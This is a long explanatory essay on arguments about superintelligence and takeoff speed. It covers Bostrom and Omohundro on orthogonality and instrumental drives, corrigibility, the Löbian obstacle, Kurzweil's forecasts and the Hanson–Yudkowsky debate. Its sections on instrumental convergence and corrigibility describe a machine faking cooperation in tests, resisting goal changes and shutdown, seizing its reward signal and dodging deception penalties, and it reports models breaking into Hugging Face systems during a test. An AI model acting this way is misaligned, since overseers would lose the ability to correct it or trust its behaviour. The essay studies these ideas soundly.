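In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the *orthogonality thesis*. It answers the common objection that a machine clever enough to outwit everyone would also be wise enough to treat them well. By intelligence, Bostrom meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A superintelligence might therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the digits of pi. He thought goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than human values.

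The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but it doesn't depend on that view. Even if some moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them, a strong enough desire for something else could outweigh them, or a machine might become very intelligent without acquiring them. Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man indifferent to any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit called this irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner, and a machine's power would come from planning. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a defense of the thesis from FHI, suggests "efficiency" as a better word than "intelligence" for this reason.

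The thesis has small exceptions. A machine with an urgent goal of becoming stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple machine might lack the memory for a complicated goal. A more important limit is that the thesis concerns only what is possible. It removes one reason for confidence, but doesn't establish which goals engineers are likely to produce.

### What almost any goal requires

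The prediction of harm comes from a second idea, which the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had put forward four years earlier. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect their goals, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources, unless their designers took explicit steps to prevent it. Bostrom called this *instrumental convergence*, because different final goals converge on the same useful means. He listed five:

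- An agent that still exists later can usually do more for its goal.
- An agent whose goal has changed will stop working for the old one, so it has a reason now to prevent the change.
- Better reasoning leads to better decisions.
- Better technology achieves more with the same materials.
- More matter and energy can serve nearly any purpose.

A machine with a modest goal could still be dangerous. Bostrom imagined one that has to make exactly thirty-two paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the machine has no reason to stop if it loses nothing by using more resources and has no better use for them.

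Bostrom also described cases where the usual means would not be worth pursuing. An agent with reliable advisors may not need to be cleverer. A sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain once it has found a rock to settle on and no longer needs to swim. An agent might even change its final goal to convince others that it will keep a promise. He acknowledged that nobody fully understood how this reasoning would apply to a machine that might have powerful rivals.

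Omohundro made a broader claim. In a talk on the paper (Self-Aware Systems, *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives*, 2009), he considered giving a system a revulsion to changing its own code. He thought the system would treat the revulsion as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a separate agent to do the improved computing. His argument depends on the system already having strong reasons to improve, and Bostrom's exceptions show that this is not always the case.

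Together, the two theses cast doubt on judging a machine's goal by its behavior in tests. A machine whose goal is to find digits of pi might cooperate for years because cooperation gets it more computers, so its good conduct would be no evidence about its goal. If it later calculated that it could get more digits by destroying humanity, Bostrom wrote, its behavior "would instantly take a sinister turn."

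Steven Pinker, who had spoken at the Institute's last Summit, rejected this picture in a 2015 essay for the website Edge and in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He argued that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. Humans have both because they evolved through competition, but intelligence is only the ability to find means to an end, and engineers need not add a desire for power. Pinker's premise is close to the orthogonality thesis. Soares and Fallenstein also saw no reason to expect a machine to desire power, but they expected it to take resources because resources are useful.

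This answers Pinker's point about dominance, but another of his objections is harder to dismiss. He argued that engineers do not normally give an untested machine a single goal and unlimited power to pursue it. They build in several requirements, test the product and fix what fails. Whether these precautions would be enough depends largely on whether early failures are small enough to survive, and therefore on the speed of the takeoff.

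### A lead that nobody can close

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other resources big enough to allow complete world domination. An agent that used that lead to remove all serious rivals would be a *singleton*, able to set policy for the whole world by itself.

Suppose two projects are six months apart and their machines' abilities double at a steady rate. If doubling takes a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it takes a month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and if it takes a week, about 67 million times. A six-month lead can therefore be an ordinary commercial advantage or an unbeatable one, depending on how fast the machines improve. Bostrom thought a fast takeoff would probably leave one project alone in front, a slow one would probably leave several close together, and a moderate one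 could go either way.

The lead might also disappear if a rival stole the software or the leader's progress slowed. An advantage doesn't always lead to domination, either. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and did not try to rule the world. Bostrom answered that governments hesitate because they are divided, afraid of losing what they have and held back by moral scruples, and that a machine might have none of these restraints. In a slow takeoff, people could still gradually lose control to many machines, but they would have time to notice failures and could use other machines against a bad one.

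### Friendly AI and the machine that understands

If the first superintelligence alone will determine the outcome, it has to be Friendly, in Yudkowsky's sense, before the intelligence explosion begins. Soares and Fallenstein divided this task into three parts: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, specifying good goals, and making sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes.

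The institutes used a 2002 experiment to show how a search for solutions can satisfy its instructions in a way nobody intended. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found that solution on a simulated board that included only the features that seemed relevant.

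Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence might know exactly what its makers had meant and not have the goal of doing it. Similarly, people know that sexual desire evolved because it leads to children, and they use contraception anyway. Pinker found it absurd that a machine intelligent enough to rewire brains would misunderstand a simple request, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not expect it to misunderstand.

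A stronger version of the objection is that designers could use the machine's understanding by giving it the goal of doing what people mean. Russell attempts this in his research on learning preferences. Today's language models interpret vague requests well, so hardly anyone still expects programmers to write out human values line by line. Getting a machine to act on its understanding in every situation is still a problem, and so is correcting it if the first attempt goes wrong.

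MIRI called a machine that accepts correction *corrigible*. MIRI's simplest test case was a machine with an off button. The designer wants to give the machine preferences that make it shut down when somebody presses the button, but give it no reason to prevent or cause the press. A penalty for deceiving the programmers doesn't solve the general problem, because a clever machine would look for behavior that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and Fallenstein had no formal solution.

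### A machine that changes itself only on proof

Even a machine that starts with good goals might lose them as it rewrites itself. Instrumental convergence gives it a reason to keep them, but it could still change them by mistake. A small chance of error in each rewrite could become a large one over hundreds of rewrites. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of error, the chance of getting through a hundred without one is about 37%.

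The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber had already designed, on paper, a machine that allows no such errors. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on self-referential statements inspired it. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with the world and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about its environment, the resources each computation uses, and a *utility function*, which scores how well the machine is doing. The search program looks for new code and a proof that switching to it now will lead to higher expected utility than carrying on unchanged. When it finds both, the machine makes the switch, which may replace any part of its software, including the search program.

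A machine that made every improvement it found might get stuck, because a small gain now could rule out a larger one later. Schmidhuber's machine avoids this by rewriting itself only when the switch is worth more than continuing to search, and the value of continuing includes any better rewrites it might still find. The machine also keeps its goal, because it uses its old utility function to judge every change.

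A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, whether because no proof exists or because it lacks the time and memory to find one. This did not trouble Schmidhuber, who reasoned that people could not do much about an unprovable improvement either, but people often improve software without proofs, by trying out changes. The design also protects whatever utility function the machine starts with, good or bad. In Schmidhuber's usual example, that function adds up the reward signals the machine receives. Soares and Fallenstein warned that machines with this kind of goal may seize control of the signal instead of doing what it was supposed to reward.

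### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Yudkowsky and a colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, described a problem for a machine that relies on proof to approve a successor like itself. Suppose machine A takes an action only after proving it safe in a formal system, T, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic plus some facts about the world. A is considering building B, a more intelligent machine that follows the same rule and uses the same T.

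A cannot work out in advance everything B will do, or B would be no more intelligent than A. MIRI named this the *Vingean principle*, after Vinge's limit on prediction. It does not make trust impossible. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue understood how it searched for moves, which gave them good grounds to believe that it was trying to win, according to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry on a site for explaining technical ideas. A needs general grounds of that kind:

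1. B acts only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. Therefore everything B does is safe.

A can read B's code to establish which rule B follows, but A also has to prove, inside T, that T's proofs of safety can be trusted. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this. It says that if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true," for some statement S, then T also proves S. So if T could prove that its safety proofs are always right, it would prove every action safe, including disastrous ones, which a sound T cannot do. A must therefore prove B's actions safe one at a time, which defeats the purpose of building a cleverer system.

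Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system containing basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true." Add "S is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system can now prove that T does not prove S. But T fails to prove S exactly when adding "S is false" causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent, which means that T proves S.

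One solution is to give A a stronger system, made of T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. A can then trust a B that uses plain T. But B's own successor will have to use something weaker than T, and after enough generations the system will be too weak to prove much. A Gödel machine can have the same problem if it tries to install a better search program, because the benefit depends on proofs that the new program has yet to find. This rules out the obvious argument for the change, but not every possible argument.

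Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to build an endless chain of agents that never falls below a chosen strength. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) instead suggests letting the successor think but not act. For a machine that edits itself, this could mean putting some of its code off limits. The drawback is that the machine can no longer redesign all of itself.

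Loosening the rules can cause the opposite failure. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes agents that put off an important task forever. An agent that has to press a button at some point may prove each day that its successor will press it, and so leave the job to the successor, which reasons the same way. In the same formal model, an agent that avoids this mistake may be unable to approve even an obviously safe rewrite of itself.

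The obstacle limits a particular kind of guarantee, but it doesn't show that a self-improving machine will lose its goals or that it can't improve. In the abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares granted that real machines would probably not base their behavior entirely on formal proofs, but thought that proofs were the best available model of how one mind could reason about a smarter one. Some of the trouble extends beyond mathematics. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and philosophy, become inconsistent once an agent can reason about its own beliefs in this way. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

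### Probabilities instead of proofs

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for an agent that reasons with probabilities. Such an agent can be 99% confident in its successor without proving anything. But ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes, which no real machine does.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offered a partial remedy. It treated each mathematical statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability as the share's price. The prices are good enough if no trader can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount and using a strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly. Among other things, a reasoner that meets this standard learns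 to give a 10% chance that some far-off digit of pi is a 7 if it has no quick way to calculate the digit. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones without falling into paradox, which is roughly the attitude A needed to take toward B.

The method is far too inefficient to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. It also produces beliefs but no decisions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) addresses decisions by studying agents that follow *updateless decision theory*, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it doesn't know exactly what it will do later.

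The assumptions are severe. Each modification can change only one of the agent's responses and cannot lead to further modifications. That leaves out recursive self-improvement, the case that made people care about the problem. The agent must also estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it knew the choice, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They would like to combine their theorem with logical induction but don't yet know how. Part of the difficulty is that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so commitments based on them would be poor. Demski wrote in *Seeking collaborators* that he knew of nobody else from the earlier work who was still pursuing the problem. He had lost interest in the approach based on proofs.

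### Do the arguments fit trained networks?

Much of this theory describes a machine with an explicit goal and code it can read. Today's neural networks get their behavior from training, and no line of code states a goal for them. A network may have a collection of habits that vary with the situation, in which case it has no single goal to protect. This objection applies most strongly to the work on proofs, because nobody can write the axioms a proof would need. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues let coding agents edit their own software and chose which to develop further by estimating their potential for improvement, without requiring proof. Amin still argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that, now that language models and verification tools have improved, self-modifying programs should have to supply a proof with each change, but such proofs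 can protect only properties that somebody has defined.

Instrumental convergence depends less on how the machine works, since training that rewards success can also reward the means of achieving it. OpenAI reported that its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as "a byproduct" of trying to solve a cybersecurity test, according to the blog post *Perhaps it is more important to trust the people*. The published accounts don't suggest that the models wanted to cause harm, and Omohundro and Bostrom expected such behavior to arise without that motive. However, using improper means to pursue one test is very different from having a lasting goal and defending it against change.

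## The case for steady acceleration

Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared a machine whose intelligence would grow far beyond human level within months or days. Ray Kurzweil also expected superhuman intelligence in this century, but he thought people would acquire it themselves by merging with their machines over several decades. He saw this as the next stage of a trend that began with the first living cells.

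### Each tool helps to make the next

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes the trend as an evolutionary process in which each stage produces more capable methods that the next stage uses. For example, engineers design new chips with software that runs on the previous chips. Success also attracts money, which adds a second kind of acceleration. In the 1940s the computer industry was a handful of projects, and by 2005 its revenue was more than a trillion dollars a year.

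Kurzweil argued that each technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a plateau. When one method approaches its plateau, people switch to another, so the overall exponential trend continues. His main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how much calculating speed $1,000 would buy. It covered five methods: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's Law, which describes only integrated circuits, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over.

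The doubling time on this chart also shrank, from three years before 1950 to two years by the mid-1960s and one year by 2001. Kurzweil explained this with a simple model. If computing power is proportional to what engineers know, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, both grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises, which he called double exponential growth. On the curve he fitted to the data, the doubling time is about four years in 1900, fourteen months in 2000 and eight months in 2045. The model assumes that new knowledge never becomes harder to find, which economists later questioned.

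Computer scientist Jaron Lanier suspected Kurzweil of choosing points that fitted his curves. Kurzweil replied in *One Half an Argument*, asking whether Lanier really imagined that a calculating device of 1901 was better value than one of 2001. The comparison leaves no doubt that computing became cheaper, but the claim that the doubling time keeps shrinking needs more support because it depends on the exact shape of the curve.

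### Why 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. He wasn't worried about errors in the estimate, because if computing power doubles every year, being wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by only about three years and four months.

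Kurzweil expected the software to come from studying the brain. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he wrote that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that scientists would understand all the brain's regions in detail within two decades. He expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that a judge could not tell their conversation from a person's. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly given 2029 as the year when an AI will be able to do everything a human can.

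Kurzweil took the date of 2045 from the hardware curve. He calculated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, about as many as ten billion human brains perform. A trillion dollars spent on computers in 2045 would add a billion times that capacity. He chose this as his threshold because he considered the change profound enough to call the Singularity. A threshold of a thousand or a trillion times would give a different year on the same curve.

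Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines because biological intelligence has a nearly fixed capacity, while machine intelligence can keep growing. He imagined microscopic robots in the brain's capillaries, communicating with neurons. Suppose these implants at first do 1% as much thinking as the brain, and the amount they do doubles every year. After seven years they do more than the brain, and after seventeen they do about 1,300 times as much. The person would have become mostly machine without being replaced by one, so Kurzweil considered the resulting civilization human.

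Kurzweil's scenario leaves sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity, with progress coming from many technologies and companies at once rather than from a single project pulling ahead of the world. He agreed with Good that machines would redesign themselves faster and faster, but thought this would continue the old trend once human engineers became too slow. Yudkowsky had argued that a trend produced by human engineers would no longer hold once faster minds took over the work. Kurzweil's data cannot settle that, because humans did the engineering behind every point on his chart. The outcome he predicted is as extreme as anyone's. He wrote that scientists a million times more intelligent and a million times faster would make a century of progress in an hour.

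### Exponentials, S-curves and hyperbolas

Much of the argument about Kurzweil concerns three curves that can look alike on a chart. The table shows an example of each, all starting at 1. The exponential doubles every year. The S-curve is a *logistic* curve with a ceiling of 1,000, and its growth depends on both its current value and its distance from that ceiling. The hyperbola is 16 / (16 − t), where t is the number of years.

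| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 2 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 4 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 | 8 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 16 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 985 | infinite |

The exponential and logistic curves are indistinguishable for the first four years. The hyperbola is far behind until the last year, but it is the only one of the three that reaches infinity at a definite date. Each of its doublings takes half as long as the one before, as in the speed explosion. The doublings of Kurzweil's double exponential also get shorter, but the curve is still finite on every date.

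People have mistaken trends for hyperbolas before. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining in the 1900s and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve," where exponential growth becomes noticeable and soon afterward explosive. But an exponential curve has no knee, and the apparent bend depends on where the chart ends. If you plot ten yearly doublings, the line seems to take off around year 7. With twenty, it seems to take off around year 17, and year 7 is part of the flat stretch.

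In his *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere and said that infinity had never been the point. He meant that the same number of doublings can have very different effects. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 80 million was also three doublings, and it changed the world. This is a good defense of the idea that steady growth can feel sudden, but it means that the knee depends on how growth affects society and can't be found from the curve alone.

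### The chart of great events

Kurzweil's most famous chart plots turning points such as the first cells, the first mammals, writing and the computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line that runs down toward the present.

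Anyone could produce such a line by choosing the right events, so Kurzweil combined fifteen lists from different sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Plotted together, the events formed a thicker line that was still straight.

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who had collected these lists for his own research, was less impressed with them. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) admitted that only twelve of the fifteen were independent. One consisted of his own guesses, another came without dates, so he added them himself, and some of the data came from sources as weak as a biology professor's class assignment. He also wondered whether the acceleration was an illusion, because people remember recent events better than distant ones. For example, someone had just told him that Facebook belonged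 on the list because it was as important as the internet. Adding lists doesn't remove this bias, since all the compilers lived at about the same time.

Kevin Kelly took the objection further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on his blog The Technium. The journalist Kevin Drum had extended Kurzweil's line to the present and found that the singularity should already be happening. Kelly argued that a person who drew the same chart in 1800 would have placed the singularity in 1800, and that it is a mirage that moves with the observer. He reposted the essay twenty years later because he thought people still had the same illusion.

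Kelly is right about exponentials, but a straight line on this particular chart can instead indicate a hyperbola. Suppose great events happened in 1000, 1500, 1750 and 1875, with each gap half as long as the last. The gaps would shrink to nothing in 2000. Somebody in 1800 who knew of the first three events could have continued the pattern and predicted 2000. They would have predicted 1800 only if their own recent past had looked as crowded to them as ours does to us. So Kelly's mirage depends on the bias in memory that worried Modis. Lists of great events compiled centuries ago would be the best test of it.

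Kurzweil replied that forecasters can extend a trend line only if the chart's time axis is linear rather than logarithmic, and that even then they have to check that new methods are available to keep the trend going. He said the event chart shows only that change has accelerated. It therefore does not support the 2045 date, which depends on the computing curve.

### Modis and the ceiling

Modis mainly objected that natural growth always turns out to be logistic. He calculated that a logistic curve and an exponential differ by about 15%, enough to be obvious, when growth has reached 13% of its ceiling. Anything that has just started to transform society might therefore have only a sevenfold increase left, far too little for a singularity.

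Kurzweil agreed that there are ceilings, but thought computing would not reach its ceiling this century because new methods would keep replacing old ones. Modis answered that a series of S-curves has a ceiling too. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and together the waves form one large S-curve.

The two men therefore disagreed mostly about where the ceiling is, which is very hard to estimate from early data. In Modis's own work, a logistic curve fitted to world population since 1900 levels off during this century, but one fitted to the last 2,000 years approaches 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700. In 2005 he put the ceiling for internet use in the United States at 72% of the population, but Fisher and Severini give the present figure as about 92%.

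Modis also made forecasts from the list of great events. A logistic fit put the next milestone in 2033. A fit he called exponential put milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with change becoming infinite a year or two after that. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis later pointed out that the first three had not appeared, and took this as confirmation that there would be no singularity. But his fit was exponential in the number of milestones, with gaps that shrank by about half each time. Measured in years, that curve is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. The missing milestones therefore count against infinite change at a fixed date, which Kurzweil had not predicted.

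In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) concluded that the expected milestone had come ten years early, with the emergence of AI in 2023. His new curve shows change slowing from now on, with nothing of comparable importance until about 2050. His data included 25 milestones that ChatGPT suggested and he then checked and edited. He had so much freedom to decide what counts as a milestone that it is hard to see which events would prove him wrong. Fisher and Severini similarly criticize both sides for fitting a single curve to many unrelated processes and then treating it as a law.

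### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the forecast on other grounds in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They argued that fast hardware is useless without the right software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists the three sources of that software they considered: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. They thought the first was unlikely by 2045 because of what they called the *complexity brake*. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the brain's structure was "getting harder" to understand as scientists learned more. They granted that a singularity might happen one day.

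In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying. His best argument against the complexity brake, which he had already used against Kelly, was that the human genome contains the instructions for growing a brain. He thought the genome would compress to between 30 and 100 million bytes because so much of it is repetition, and concluded that the brain's design must be about a billion times simpler than the finished organ. That limits how much there is to discover, but it doesn't show that the discovery is easy. A short program can behave in ways that take people decades to understand, and carrying out the genome's instructions also depends on the chemistry of a living cell.

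Neither Kurzweil nor Allen and Greaves foresaw that companies would build capable AI by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without first explaining how the whole brain works. Allen and Greaves were right to doubt Kurzweil's timetable for such an explanation, which neuroscientists still do not have.

### Hardware since 2010 and the second book

The hardware trend continued after 2010, but more slowly than Kurzweil had projected. Nvidia launched its GTX 580 graphics card in November 2010 at $499 and its RTX 4090 in October 2022 at $1,599. Based on Nvidia's specifications and these launch prices, the table roughly compares the computing power $1,000 bought with the curve Kurzweil had fitted in 2001.

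| Trillions of calculations per second for $1,000 | 2010 | 2022 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's curve | 2 | 9,200 | 12 months |
| Nvidia cards, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 3 | 52 | 3 years |
| Nvidia cards, best available for neural networks | 3 | 410 | 20 months |

Kurzweil's curve was slightly too low for 2010, but for 2022 it was too high by a factor of more than 20, even after allowing for the special circuits that do the less precise arithmetic neural networks can tolerate. On these figures, growth was still exponential, but the doubling time had stopped shrinking. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), a blog post by an investor who later extended Kurzweil's chart to 2016, still describes the trend as a double exponential lasting more than a century. The doubling time matters for the 2045 date because, if computing power for neural networks keeps doubling every 20 months,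 $1,000 will not buy 10²⁶ calculations a second until the 2080s.

Kurzweil nevertheless kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI* (2024), and he still predicted that humans would merge with machines. He mainly changed his view of how machines would reach the human level, giving large neural networks the leading role that he had given brain scanning in 2005. He remained optimistic, and Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, criticized him for neglecting the ethical and social problems that such a transformation would bring.

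## The case for a fast transition without a single runaway machine

Robin Hanson, the economist who had questioned Vinge in 1998, thought the world economy had grown through long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the last, rather than along the single accelerating curve that Kurzweil fitted to history. Another jump in the growth rate could make output double in weeks or months. Hanson's forecast is nearly as dramatic as Bostrom's, but he expected many competing firms to share in the growth, as they had in the Industrial Revolution, rather than one machine to pull ahead of everyone else.

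### Three speeds of growth

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, looked for a formula to describe world output over the past two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, but until a few centuries ago most people lived close to subsistence, so population is a fair guide to output. The economic historian Brad De Long had turned population estimates into a series of output figures, and Hanson updated the oldest ones.

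A sum of exponential curves fitted the series with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for a hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. In the exponential fit, output doubled about every 230,000 years among foragers, every 860 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. A fourth curve, with a doubling time of 58 years, covered the slow changeover from farming to industry.

Hanson calls each of these periods a growth mode. A new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy. Such parts appear all the time, but nearly all slow down once they are limited by the size of the surrounding economy. Very rarely, one changes the economy so much that total output starts to grow at the new rate. Hanson suggested that a mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, which would explain why it did not start sooner.

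Output grew about 270 times as fast under farming as among foragers, and about 57 times as fast under industry as under farming. Another 57-fold increase in the growth rate would shorten output's doubling time from 15 years to about three months, and a 270-fold increase would shorten it to about three weeks.

This is a lot to conclude from two jumps. Only two of the series' 54 figures are for dates before 10,000 BC, so those two represent nearly the whole two million years. Hanson added an earlier jump by counting the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, but brain size doesn't measure economic output.

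The forecast also depends on the formula. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a message to an email list that June, put the next doubling time at between one month and four years. The formula Hanson came to prefer, which lets one mode blend gradually into the next, gave 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of another version of the paper, he wrote that the data "weakly" suggested the doubling time might be a matter of days. His preferred formula also implied that if industry had lasted for as many doublings as farming or foraging, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. The record is decent evidence that growth can change pace enormously, but it is little help in predicting when that will happen again or how fast the next mode will be.

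### An economy of copied workers

Hanson's main candidate for the next mode was whole brain emulation. Firms can build machines quickly, but it takes about twenty years to raise and educate a worker, so a shortage of labor soon limits growth. If a firm could run a trained worker's brain as software, it could add workers as fast as it could build computers.

He described the result in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, using ordinary economics and social science to work out how emulated people, or "ems," would live. Most ems would be copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive humans. A typical em would think about a thousand times as fast as a person, and the economy would double every month or so. Because anyone could copy a good worker, competition would push wages down to roughly the cost of running an em. Ordinary humans could no longer earn a living by working, but those who owned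 property or shares could become rich. The era might last only one or two calendar years.

An emulation would have human abilities even if no one knew how they worked. A project therefore couldn't win this race by being the first to understand intelligence, which is how Yudkowsky expected one to win.

### UberTool

The two men argued about this at length in late 2008 and again in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street. MIRI collected both debates in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden leap in a single AI's intelligence.

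Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Many tools help people improve other tools, and UberTool has found some that improve one another unusually quickly. It plans to sell almost nothing and keep its improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

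The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. He had understood very early what computers would make possible and led a skilled team for years. But the team's tools did not make it radically more productive, even at improving tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

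Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because a better mouse helps an engineer without improving the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that rewrites itself improves the thing that makes the improvements. He thought this also explained why the human brain had let one species take over the world, while Engelbart's tools had not let his team do the same.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far one competitor can pull ahead. The lead tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be small when firms buy from one another, follow the same standards or can find out what their rivals are doing. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but farming and industry had much less unequal results. Hanson attributed this difference mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky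 agreed with the whole list but gave most weight to accumulated advantage. He also added another condition, how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed more sharply about what intelligence consists of. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the predictions in the debate, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that about ten insights, and perhaps only one or two important ones, separated the AI of the day from superhuman AI. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human. If so, a small team could build such an AI first, and it might leap ahead within weeks or hours.

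Hanson thought an AI's abilities would come mostly from what he called content, the knowledge and skills that people have built up over time, and much less from a clever general design. In 2011 he imagined a group of people with improved brains living alone in a forest, and said everyone else would still outcompete them because civilization has accumulated so much content. Yudkowsky had already argued that humans overtook other animals, which had a head start of millions of years, because of the design of the human brain.

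The two examples are compatible. A better brain allowed people to accumulate knowledge, which over many thousands of years gave them most of their power. A takeoff depends on how quickly a machine could do the same, and whether it would have to rely on the work of others.

### Which view modern AI fits

The debate contains several predictions that later AI could test. One concerns Cyc, a long-running project to write down common knowledge by hand as logical statements. Hanson said he would expect serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if its founder, Lenat, was nearly right about the importance of knowledge. The table compares the main predictions with what happened.

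| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc promising? | No | Yes | The leading AI systems don't use it |
| Will AI or emulation come first? | Probably AI | Emulation, by a small margin | AI is far ahead |
| Can AI systems share what they learn? | Only with difficulty, because their designs differ | Yes, as designs become more alike | Most large systems use similar designs, and developers often reuse trained networks |
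| What will drive progress? | Better algorithms | More computing power and content | Progress has depended on huge increases in computing power |
| Can a good design do without human knowledge? | Mostly | No | DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, but language models learn from vast amounts of human writing |

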